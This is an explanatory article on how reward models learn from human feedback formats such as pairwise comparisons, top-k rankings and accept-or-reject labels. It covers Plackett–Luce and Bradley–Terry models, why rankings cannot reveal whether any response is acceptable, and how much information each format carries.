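# Learning from partial rankings and acceptability thresholds in human feedback

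## The kinds of feedback and the model behind them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most readers can recognize one. Paid workers, called labelers or annotators, read a prompt and some responses generated by a language model and record a judgment, such as that one response is better than another. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments.

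A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the utility (or reward) of that response. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs the score. When the data are pairs, training raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard loss for a pair as $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into a probability.

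The finished reward model has two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to favor responses that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score, without retraining the language model. In both cases, labelers see only a tiny share of all responses, and the reward model's score substitutes for their judgment on the rest.

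### One prompt, seven kinds of answer

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, and a language model writes four responses. Response A warns that ibuprofen can work against some of these drugs, explains why, and refers the user to a pharmacist. Response B gives the same warning without the explanation. Response C discusses painkillers in general and doesn't quite answer the question. Response D says that the combination is always fine. A labeler ranks them A, B, C, D from best to worst, and would let only A and B be shown to a real user. The feedback recorded from this labeler depends on what the labeler is asked.

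| Question put to the labeler | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Full ranking | A > B > C > D |
| Top two, in order | A > B, and both above C and D |
| Best two, unordered | A and B above C and D |
| Best only | A above B, C and D |
| One pairwise comparison, here B against C | B > C |
| Accept or reject each response | A and B accepted, C and D rejected |
| "None is acceptable", offered for the whole set | Not chosen, so at least one response passes |

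A top-k ranking orders the k best responses and leaves the rest unordered below them. The top-two answer is a top-k ranking with k = 2, and the best-only answer is one with k = 1.

The first five rows compare responses with each other, while the last two compare them with the labeler's own standard for an acceptable response, called the acceptability threshold. A stricter labeler who would reject all four responses could still fill in the first five rows the same way. If that labeler had been able to press "none is acceptable", the record would show that all four fall below the threshold but not how they rank.

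### From noisy utility to choice probabilities

Labelers often disagree with each other, and the same labeler may answer the same question differently a week later. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions, its training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Choosing the best of four options is harder. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on about 60% of such choices for two of their tasks, where random guessing would give 25%. Each answer is therefore best treated as a random draw, and the statistical model has to specify what determines the probability of each possible answer.

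The usual assumption is that each response $i$ has a fixed utility $u_i$, that the labeler perceives it with some random error, and that the labeler picks whichever response looks best at that moment:

$$U_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, for which $P(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. The choice weight of a response is the exponential of its utility, $w_i = e^{u_i}$. Let responses A, B, C and D have weights 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, which correspond to utilities of about 1.39, 0.69, 0 and −0.69. The option of rejecting everything also has a weight, 1 in this example, but we leave it out of the calculations for now.

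A change of variable makes the result easy to see. Put $T_i = e^{-U_i}$, so that the response with the highest perceived utility has the smallest $T$. The Gumbel formula then gives $P(T_i > t) = e^{-w_i t}$, which is the law of a waiting time for an event that happens at rate $w_i$. The choice works like a race between alarm clocks: A's clock rings at a rate of 4 per hour, B's at 2, C's at 1, D's at 0.5, and the labeler picks the first to ring. The chance that a given clock rings first is its share of the total rate:

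$$P(i \text{ is best in } S) = \int_0^\infty w_i e^{-w_i t} \prod_{j \ne i} e^{-w_j t}\, dt = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}.$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model, $P(i \succ j) = w_i/(w_i + w_j) = \sigma(u_i - u_j)$. The labeler prefers A to B with probability 4/6, or 0.67, and A to D with probability 4/4.5, or 0.89. The reward model loss given earlier is the negative logarithm of this probability.

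Gumbel noise is chosen partly because it simplifies the algebra, but there are other reasons to use the resulting formula, which Ernst Zermelo first wrote down in the 1920s for chess. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many arguments that lead to it. One treats an item's perceived quality as the maximum of many small stimuli, which for many kinds of stimuli leads to a Gumbel distribution. Taking the average instead gives normally distributed noise and a rival model, Thurstone–Mosteller, but the two models usually give very similar fits to pairwise data, so the exact shape of the noise matters little for pairs. The independence of the errors is a much stronger assumption, and it starts to matter once labelers see more than two responses.

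Rankings follow from the same race. Waiting times of this kind have no memory: once A's clock has rung, the time already elapsed tells nothing about when the others will ring, and the race among B, C and D starts afresh. So the labeler in effect picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of what remains, and so on. This is the Plackett–Luce model. For $n$ responses in the order $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_n$,

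$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_{y_i}}{w_{y_i} + w_{y_{i+1}} + \dots + w_{y_n}}.$$

For the order A, B, C, D that comes to

$$\frac{4}{7.5} \times \frac{2}{3.5} \times \frac{1}{1.5} \times \frac{0.5}{0.5} \approx 0.203.$$

The most likely of the 24 possible orders thus occurs about one time in five. The reverse order, D, C, B, A, has probability 1/315, or about 0.003.

The probability of a top-k ranking is the product of only the first k factors. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) writes out this formula for training language models directly on such rankings. The unranked responses still appear in every denominator because the labeler could have chosen them at each step. The ordered answer "A, then B" has probability (4/7.5) × (2/3.5) ≈ 0.305, which equals the sum of the probabilities of the two full rankings that begin that way. Adding the probability of "B,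 then A", which is (2/7.5) × (4/5.5) ≈ 0.194, gives a probability of 0.499 that A and B are the best two in either order. If the labeler names only the best response, the answer A has probability 4/7.5 ≈ 0.533.

### The independence property

Under this model, the odds between two responses do not depend on what else the labeler sees. A is chosen twice as often as B both when the two appear alone (0.667 against 0.333) and when all four responses appear (0.533 against 0.267). Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce instead took it as an axiom of choice and derived the weights from it.

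The property becomes implausible when some responses are near copies of each other. If the ibuprofen example also included A′, a paraphrase of A with the same weight, the model would predict shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for A, A′ and B. But a labeler who happens to like A's explanation today will also like the paraphrase, so the errors are no longer independent. If two labelers in three prefer the substance of A to that of B, A and A′ would realistically split those two thirds, giving each of the three responses a one-third share. A reward model fitted to those choices would rate A and B equally. With a second paraphrase, A's share would fall to 2/9, below B's 1/3, and the fitted model would rate B above A, even though no labeler's opinion of the two had changed.

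*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) produced this reversal in an actual reward model. The experiment used one prompt, on whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, with short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also served as the simulated annotator, prompted to want an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one otherwise. It chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases, however many responses it was shown. When each training comparison contained one answer from each source, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each comparison contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model gave the higher scores to GPT-3.5's answers. The experiment shows that the failure can happen at realistic scale, but because it used one prompt, simulated labelers and a deliberately lopsided mix,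 it does not show how often the failure happens in ordinary data.

There is reason to expect the conditions for it, though. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that samples from one language model tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, each worded in many ways. They also warn that pairwise comparisons give only partial protection. When labelers disagree for lasting reasons, a flexible Bradley–Terry fit orders responses by how often each beats a randomly drawn competitor, so near copies can change the order by changing the pool of competitors.

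Near copies are the clearest case, but people also shift toward an option when a plainly inferior version of it appears beside it, and toward whichever option looks like a compromise. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) lists both effects, then tests an AI decision model called Jev for similar behavior. Every added option moved Jev's odds between the original two by more than random variation could explain. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise found independence to be the weakest of six rationality axioms across the language models tested. Developers should not expect to remove the problem by replacing human labelers with AI judges.

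### What developers have collected

Early projects tried several of the formats in the table. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors two video clips of a simulated robot or a game, each a second or two long. The contractors could answer that one was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The team discarded the pairs that contractors could not compare. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four text samples and fitted the reward model with the best-only probability above. For InstructGPT in 2022, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt. The developers then split each ranking into all the pairs it implies, six for four responses and 36 for nine, and trained on those.

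Most later datasets keep only pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that pairs are simple and fit directly into probabilistic choice models. Developers tend to discard additional information even when they have it. Tang and Feng note that many academic studies score several responses with an existing reward model and keep only the highest and the lowest. Graded answers ("much better", "slightly better") are also usually reduced to a chosen and a rejected response. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large public dataset with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, collected three to five graded judgments for each pair of responses. It excluded pairs whose judgments averaged to a tie from reward-model training.

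Absolute judgments have played a smaller part. InstructGPT's labelers also answered yes-or-no questions about faults such as harmful advice, but those answers were used to evaluate the models, while the reward model was trained on the rankings. Chat products collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their users. How the leading companies combine these kinds of feedback today is largely unknown, because the collection of preference data is among the most opaque parts of the process, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

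### Identification and precision

A feedback format can fail to identify a quantity, meaning that even unlimited data of that kind would not determine it, or it can identify the quantity but yield an imprecise estimate from the data available. These problems call for different remedies.

In the comparison of A with B, the true difference in utility is 0.69. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.21 with 100 independent comparisons and about 0.02 with 10,000. But no number of comparisons can show whether A is any good, because weights of 40 and 20 predict exactly the same answers as weights of 4 and 2. Finding that out requires asking the labeler a different question.

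If the Plackett–Luce model holds, best-only choices from the four responses identify the same ratios of weights as full rankings do, since the shares 0.533, 0.267, 0.133 and 0.067 already contain them. However, it takes fewer full rankings than best-only choices to estimate those ratios equally precisely. The fitting method can also affect precision without changing what the estimate converges to. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared using the Plackett–Luce probability of each ranking directly with splitting the ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did. For reward functions that are linear in known features of the response, they proved that both methods converge on the true reward and that the direct method has the smaller variance in large samples.

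All of this assumes the model holds. When the independence property fails, fitting the model to pairs and to longer lists can give different utilities, and more data then makes the wrong answer look more certain. Xu and colleagues proved a version of this for a population split into two groups. With three or more responses per question and a large enough surplus of responses that suit the majority, the trained language model ends up producing only what the minority wants as the data grow without limit.

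## What comparisons identify and what no ranking can

Under the Plackett–Luce model, best-only choices identify the ratios of choice weights, and therefore the differences in utility between the responses to a prompt. A top-k or full ranking identifies nothing further, because the probability of every ranking depends only on these ratios. Pairwise comparisons also identify the ratios if a chain of compared pairs links all the responses.

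A full ranking improves precision and also lets the developer test the model. With four responses, the model has three utility differences to estimate. If annotators choose only the best response, there are four choice probabilities, but they sum to one, so only three can vary freely. The model can fit any values of these three exactly, so a false model fits as well as a true one. Longer rankings provide more free probabilities than the model has parameters, and each extra one adds a restriction that the data could violate.

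| Feedback on four responses | Free probabilities | Utility differences | Restrictions to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best only, from all four | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All six pairs | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Top two, in order | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| Full ranking | 23 | 3 | 20 |

One restriction is that B and C keep odds of 2 to 1 once the labeler has set A aside. If C usually came second behind A, the model would be false, and first-place shares from the full set would never reveal it. (Best-only choices from several different subsets would.)

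Comparisons also measure utility differences only relative to the noise in labelers' answers. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write the Bradley–Terry probability as $\sigma((u_i - u_j)/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the scale of the Gumbel noise. A labeler with twice the utility differences and twice the noise is equally likely to give each answer, so setting $\tau = 1$ just measures utility in units of noise. That is harmless if the noise is the same everywhere. But Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, let the standard deviation of normally distributed noise differ between responses. They show that multiplying every mean utility and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all comparison probabilities unchanged. Since labelers compare responses only within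 a prompt, that number could differ between prompts.

### What is lost without the model

The equivalence between formats depends entirely on the Plackett–Luce formula. Without it, top-k rankings identify the distribution of the top k places and nothing about the order below them. Take only A, B and C, with first-place shares of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and consider two populations of labelers:

| Ranking | Share in population 1 | Share in population 2 |
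|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 4/7 | 0 |
| A > C > B | 0 | 4/7 |
| B > A > C | 2/7 | 0 |
| B > C > A | 0 | 2/7 |
| C > A > B | 1/7 | 0 |
| C > B > A | 0 | 1/7 |

When people pick only the best of the three responses, the two populations produce the same first-place shares, yet 6/7 of the first population prefer B to C and only 2/7 of the second do. A Plackett–Luce model fitted to those shares would predict 2/3 for both. That number comes from the model's formula, since the data are compatible with anything from 2/7 to 6/7. This matters whenever A is unavailable and a system has to choose between B and C.

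Pairwise comparisons cannot always distinguish populations with different rankings. Suppose half of the labelers rank A > B > C and the other half rank C > B > A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all six orders were equally common. But nobody in the divided population ranks B first, whereas a third of the labelers would if all six orders were equally common. Only full rankings identify the whole distribution of rankings without assuming a model.

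### What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers when the model is false

Under Bradley–Terry, some set of utilities can reproduce the pairwise choice probabilities exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. This is because each comparison's log-odds equal a difference in utility, and the differences around a loop cancel: $(u_1-u_2)+(u_2-u_3)+(u_3-u_1)=0$. Dong and colleagues give an example that fails this test, in which response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each with probability 2/3. Each comparison has log-odds of ln 2, so the loop sums to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, and no set of utilities can fit all three comparisons.

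Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, looked for such loops in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two language models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). Bradley–Terry is therefore not exactly true of these votes, but it comes close. The best-fitting scores lose only about 0.003 bits of information per comparison. The votes pool many prompts and users, and pooling can itself produce loops and can hide larger failures of Bradley–Terry on particular prompts.

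Developers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model whether or not it holds. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model that minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true preference probabilities and its own. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the model holds, the fit recovers the true probabilities for the pairs that labelers compare. Otherwise, it finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, which depends on which pairs the developer chose to collect.

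Their simulation separates this error from ordinary sampling error. They built two sets of preference probabilities with the same best Bradley–Terry approximation, but only one set fit the model exactly. After 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to those of the best approximation in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points where the model held and 6.6 points where it did not. More comparisons would shrink the first error toward zero, but the second would stay above some positive minimum.

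The approximation can reverse an order that every pairwise majority matches. Xing constructs a case with three responses, here called X, Y and Z, whose true order is X, Y, Z. At one setting of the example, X beats Y 60% of the time and Z 60% of the time, while Y beats Z 88% of the time. If each pair appears equally often, the fitted model ranks Y above X, because it then orders responses by total wins, and Y's win rates add up to 1.28 against 1.20 for X. If there were only a quarter as many comparisons between Y and Z as between each of the other pairs, the same fit would put X first.

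In Xing's account, such patterns arise because some differences are hard to notice. X may be far better than Z, but only careful checking shows it, while Y's advantage over Z is obvious. The observed log-odds are then the true difference multiplied by the labeler's attention to it, plus any default tendency, such as a liking for long answers. Xing proves that comparison probabilities alone cannot separate these three quantities. An even split between a sound answer on ibuprofen and a fluent, dangerous one could mean that the two are equally good or that the labelers missed the danger. The votes from Chatbot Arena are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

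Pukdee and colleagues show that preference probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model if and only if they match those of some process that draws the preferred and rejected responses independently for each prompt. Developers can use this condition to anticipate when the model may fit poorly. For example, if someone wrote each preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two responses are far from independent, so there is reason to doubt the model.

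### Two worlds with the same rankings

Even if the model holds perfectly, longer rankings are no better than pairs at showing whether a response is any good. Add a constant $c$ to the utility of every response to a prompt. Each factor in the Plackett–Luce formula becomes

$$\frac{e^{u_i+c}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_j+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{u_i}}{e^{c}\sum_{j} e^{u_j}} = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_j}},$$

where the sum runs over the responses not yet ranked. The constant cancels from every factor, so the probability of every ranking stays the same. It follows that the probabilities of pairwise, best-only and top-k answers stay the same too.

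The result holds for any noise distribution, not just Gumbel, even if the errors are correlated. If the labeler perceives each response as $u_i + \varepsilon_i$, adding $c$ to all of these values never changes their order. A more realistic choice model therefore does not help identify $c$, as long as the labeler's answer depends only on how the responses compare with each other.

Now suppose that the labeler's acceptability threshold is a utility of 0, which corresponds to a choice weight of 1. Multiply the four weights of the running example by 10 to get one world, and divide them by 10 to get another:

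| Response | Weight in world 1 | Utility in world 1 | Weight in world 2 | Utility in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 3.69 | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| B | 20 | 3.00 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| C | 10 | 2.30 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| D | 5 | 1.61 | 0.05 | −3.00 |

All four responses are acceptable in world 1 and none is in world 2. The ranking A, B, C, D has probability (40/75) × (20/35) × (10/15) ≈ 0.203 in world 1 and (0.4/0.75) × (0.2/0.35) × (0.1/0.15) ≈ 0.203 in world 2. Each of the other 23 rankings also has the same probability in both worlds. A developer therefore can't learn which world the labelers are in from full rankings, however many they collect.

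A safety rule built from rankings alone therefore can't do better than a coin flip in the worst case. Any procedure that uses ranking data to decide whether to pass response A will pass it with the same probability $p$ in both worlds, because the data have the same distribution in both. It wrongly accepts A with probability $p$ in world 2 and wrongly rejects A with probability $1-p$ in world 1, and at least one of these is 50% or more. Prior beliefs about the two worlds don't remove this limit, because rankings can't update them. A developer who starts out thinking world 1 is three times as likely as world 2 will still think so after a million rankings.

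A reward model outputs a definite number for A, but the level of that number comes from a convention or an accident of training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) mentions that earlier projects shifted rewards so that they averaged zero for every prompt. Applied to these four responses, that convention gives A, B, C and D scores of 1.04, 0.35, −0.35 and −1.04 in both worlds. A positive score then means "better than the average response to this prompt", and in world 2 A and B have positive scores even though both are unacceptable. Choosing the preferred response from a larger pool doesn't fix the level either. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that pairs whose winner is the best of N candidates still determine the reward only up to an additive constant.

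Comparisons would separate the two worlds if they included a response whose quality is already known, such as a refusal that the labeler considers just good enough. But someone must first judge that the refusal is just good enough, and that judgment is not a comparison between responses. Accept-or-reject labels supply the same kind of information directly.

### The constant that direct preference optimization cancels

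The same invariance makes one of the most popular training methods possible. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning: maximize the expected reward $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible model has the form

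$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term takes a lot of computation because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. The resulting loss depends only on the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the two responses.

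The cancellation does not harm training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a prompt-specific constant produce the same preferences and the same optimal model, so training does not need the constant that comparisons fail to identify.

But the constant distinguishes the two worlds. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that the reference model writes only A, B, C and D, each equally often. Then $Z$ is 18.75 in world 1 and 0.1875 in world 2. In both worlds, the optimal model writes A 53% of the time, B 27%, C 13% and D 7%, but in world 2 all four answers are unacceptable. Longer rankings don't distinguish the worlds either, because the top-k training objectives that Tang and Feng derive also contain only differences between responses.

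DPO's scores are also relative in that they measure how far the model has moved from the reference. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show that the loss can fall while the rejected response remains more likely than the preferred one. If the reference model writes D 100 times as often as A, the optimal model at $\beta = 1$ raises A's odds against D eightfold and still writes D 12.5 times as often. Yang and colleagues present this as a failure of DPO to match reinforcement learning, but their formula gives the same optimum for reinforcement learning with the same penalty, and $Z(x)$ cancels whichever response the optimal model favors. So neither method guarantees that the preferred response ends up more likely, especially when the penalty is strong and the reference model is poor.

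### Trade-offs between prompts

Rankings can also leave out how much one prompt matters relative to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm that relies only on which response is better on each prompt can always select the best available model, or policy. Their proof uses two prompts and two policies.

Suppose policy 1 gives the better answer to the ibuprofen question, and policy 2 writes the better birthday message. One developer cares more about the medical answer and prefers policy 1 overall, while another cares more about the message and prefers policy 2. They agree on which response is better for each prompt, so their labels are identical. Any algorithm trained on these labels selects the same policy for both developers, so one of them gets the policy they like less.

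The missing quantity here is the scale of utilities on each prompt relative to the others. A policy's overall value is the sum of its expected utilities across prompts, so adding a constant to the utility of every response on the ibuprofen prompt raises both policies' values equally. Multiplying all the utilities on that prompt by 10, however, makes the medical answer count for ten times as much. Whitfill and Slocum show that two reward functions always rank policies the same way only if they differ by prompt-specific constants and one positive factor common to all prompts.

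One objection is that the theorem treats each label as showing only which option is preferred, whereas under Bradley–Terry the frequency of disagreement also reveals the size of the difference. If the noise were the same on every prompt, repeated comparisons would identify the sizes and the proof would fail. Whitfill and Slocum reply that nearly everyone prefers a text without a spelling mistake to the same text with one, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the choice frequencies are almost equal even though the stakes differ. This reply is persuasive, since how reliably people notice a difference need not match how much it matters. The two also note that real datasets usually hold only one comparison per pair, so the frequency can't be measured.

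Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, model training as learning which of a fixed set of existing capabilities to use for each query. For any algorithm that learns from rankings alone, even noiseless and unlimited ones, there is some utility function for which the best achievable model outperforms the one the algorithm produces by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of capabilities. This is a worst-case result and does not predict the loss in ordinary training.

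They also show that noise helps only if the developer knows its form. Suppose the probability of preferring one response to another is $u_i/(u_i+u_j)$, so that utility is the choice weight itself rather than its logarithm. Multiplying all utilities on one query by 10 then changes no choice probability, so the importance of that query again cannot be recovered from the comparisons. However, a small number of numerical judgments is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor, and that number grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of capabilities.

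Whitfill and Slocum collected numerical judgments by asking labelers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 answers. A modified version of DPO then fits the difference in reward between the two responses to the stated amount, rather than using only which response the labeler preferred.

The most direct test used pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could say which policy they preferred overall. Training on stated amounts favored the preferred policy in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on stated amounts favored the preferred policy 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%. Verdicts alone were usually enough, but the amounts helped where the trade-off was difficult.

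The evidence from full training runs is weaker. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate was 5.9% with stated amounts and 3.8% with ordinary DPO. On held-out comparisons, training with stated amounts favored the preferred response 51.6% of the time, and ordinary DPO did so 51.1% of the time. Weighting each comparison by the stated amount widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%, while ordinary DPO did better on differences of style. This is the pattern to expect if the amounts direct training toward the improvements that matter most, but the differences are modest and have no error bars.

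Willingness to pay still measures only differences between responses. It puts the ibuprofen question and the birthday message on a common scale, but the labeler would pay the same amount to move from D to A whether all four responses are acceptable or none is.

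## How much information a top-k ranking carries

If the Plackett–Luce model holds, the main gain from longer rankings is precision. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, but the gain is smaller than these counts imply because the pairs overlap. If a labeler puts A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C.

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine a parameter. It is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the parameter's true value, so a sharper peak there allows a more precise estimate. The information from independent answers adds up, and the variance of any unbiased estimate is at least one divided by the total information (the Cramér–Rao bound).

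A comparison that goes one way with probability $p$ carries information $p(1-p)$ about the difference in utility. For A against B, that is 2/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.22. A hundred comparisons carry about 22.2, so the standard error is $1/\sqrt{22.2}$ ≈ 0.21, the figure given earlier. A comparison of two equally good responses carries the maximum, 0.25. A comparison whose result is almost certain in advance carries very little.

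### From one choice to a whole ranking

Suppose a labeler picks the best of $r$ responses. The log-probability that response $i$ wins is $u_i - \log\sum_j e^{u_j}$. The second derivative with respect to any one utility $u_i$ is $-p_i(1-p_i)$, whichever response wins, where $p_i$ is the probability that the labeler chooses $i$. So the choice carries information $p_i(1-p_i)$ about $u_i$. The sum over all the responses is

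$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = 1-\sum_i p_i^2 = 1-\frac{1}{r},$$

where the last step assumes that the responses are equally good, so that each $p_i$ is $1/r$. For a pair, the sum is 1/2.

A top-k ranking of $m$ responses consists of $k$ such choices, the first from $m$ responses and the last from $m-k+1$, and their information adds up:

$$\sum_{r=m-k+1}^{m}\left(1-\frac1r\right) = k-(H_m-H_{m-k}), \qquad H_m = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m, \quad H_0 = 0.$$

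Dividing by the 1/2 that a single pair carries gives the worth of the ranking in independent pairwise comparisons:

$$N(m,k) = 2\,[\,k-(H_m-H_{m-k})\,].$$

Equally good responses are interchangeable, so a ranking carries the same information about the difference between any two of them. It therefore gives exactly the same precision as $N$ independent comparisons spread evenly over all the pairs.

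| Answer | Worth with 4 responses | Worth with 9 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Best only | 1.50 | 1.78 |
| Top two, in order | 2.83 | 3.53 |
| Top three, in order | 3.83 | 5.24 |
| Full ranking | 3.83 | 12.34 |
| Pairs contained in the full ranking | 6 | 36 |

With four responses, the top three places determine the fourth. With nine, the successive choices carry 1.78, 1.75, 1.71, 1.67, 1.6, 1.5, 1.33 and 1 times as much information as a choice between two responses, so the benefit of ranking further places declines gradually. This assumes that labelers rank the lower places as carefully as the first, which is doubtful.

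A best-only choice from $m$ responses carries as much information as $2(1-1/m)$ pairwise comparisons, which is always less than 2 and reaches only 1.98 with 100 responses. Per response read, a pair yields 0.5 of a comparison, while choosing the best of four yields 0.375 and the best of nine yields 0.20. Full rankings yield more than pairs, with 0.96 for four responses and 1.37 for nine.

When the responses are equally good, most of the information in a top-k ranking comes from which responses are in the top k, and their order adds little. The same calculation gives 2.72 comparisons for the best two of four without their order and 2.83 with it. For the best three of nine, the figures are 5.17 without the order and 5.24 with it.

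The formula agrees with published bounds. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) proves a Cramér–Rao bound for full rankings that discounts the information in a ranking of $m$ items by the factor $1 - H_m/m$. The total before the discount is $m$, so the discounted total is $m - H_m$, which matches the formula above with $k = m$. For top-k rankings, *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) derives a bound in which the discount reduces the total from $k$ to $k-(H_m-H_{m-k})$.

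Hajek and colleagues also tested their bound in a simulation with 1,024 items. They cut long rankings into shorter ones while keeping the total number of items shown the same. Replacing rankings of all the items with pairs raised the squared error about fourfold when the items were equally good. That matches the bound, since the discount factor is 1/4 for pairs and close to 1 for very long rankings. When the items' utilities ranged from −2 to 2, the error rose about sixfold.

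### Good responses get most of the information

When responses differ in quality, labelers' choices become more predictable and carry less information in total, and that information is spread unevenly. If A, B, C and D have weights 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, a full ranking carries as much information as 3.07 comparisons between equals, down from 3.83 when all four are equally good. Ranking only the top two carries as much as 2.30 comparisons, and choosing only the best carries as much as 1.24.

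Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, give the general formula for the information on each response. At every stage at which a response is still in the running, it gains $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its chance of being chosen next, averaged over the responses that the labeler might already have removed. Applied to the running example, the formula gives these shares of the information in a full ranking:

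| Response | Choice weight | Best only | Top two, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 67% | 95% |
| B | 2 | 45% | 85% |
| C | 1 | 28% | 66% |
| D | 0.5 | 20% | 50% |

If the four were equally good, every response would get 39% from a best-only choice and 74% from the top two.

The number of places ranked greatly affects how precise the estimates are. A exceeds B by 0.69 in utility, and C exceeds D by the same amount. With 100 best-only choices, the standard error is 0.24 for the A–B difference and 0.47 for the C–D difference. With 100 top-two rankings, the standard errors are 0.19 and 0.29, and with 100 full rankings they are 0.19 and 0.20. Top-two rankings are therefore nearly as good as full rankings for telling A from B, but it would take about 560 best-only choices to separate C from D as precisely as 100 full rankings do.

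The best format therefore depends on what the reward model is used for. For best-of-N sampling, errors in ranking the bad responses against each other matter little as long as the model scores them all below the good ones. Top-k rankings are poor training data for a model that has to detect dangerous answers like D.

Khetan and Oh show the same pattern on a larger scale. They simulated 16,000 rankings, each of 128 items drawn at random from 1,024. When each ranking revealed its top 16 places, the errors were much larger for weak items than for strong ones. When it revealed 16 places scattered at random through the ranking, the errors were about the same for all items.

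Asking only about the worst items leaves the best ones poorly estimated instead. In another simulation, Khetan and Oh used only pairs drawn from the bottom eight places of each list. About 200 of the strongest items never appeared in any comparison, and the overall error barely fell as data accumulated. For the weakest 400 items, however, the error fell in inverse proportion to the number of lists. A developer who mainly wants to detect bad responses could reasonably ask raters for the worst ones, or for both the best and the worst.

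### When larger sets help

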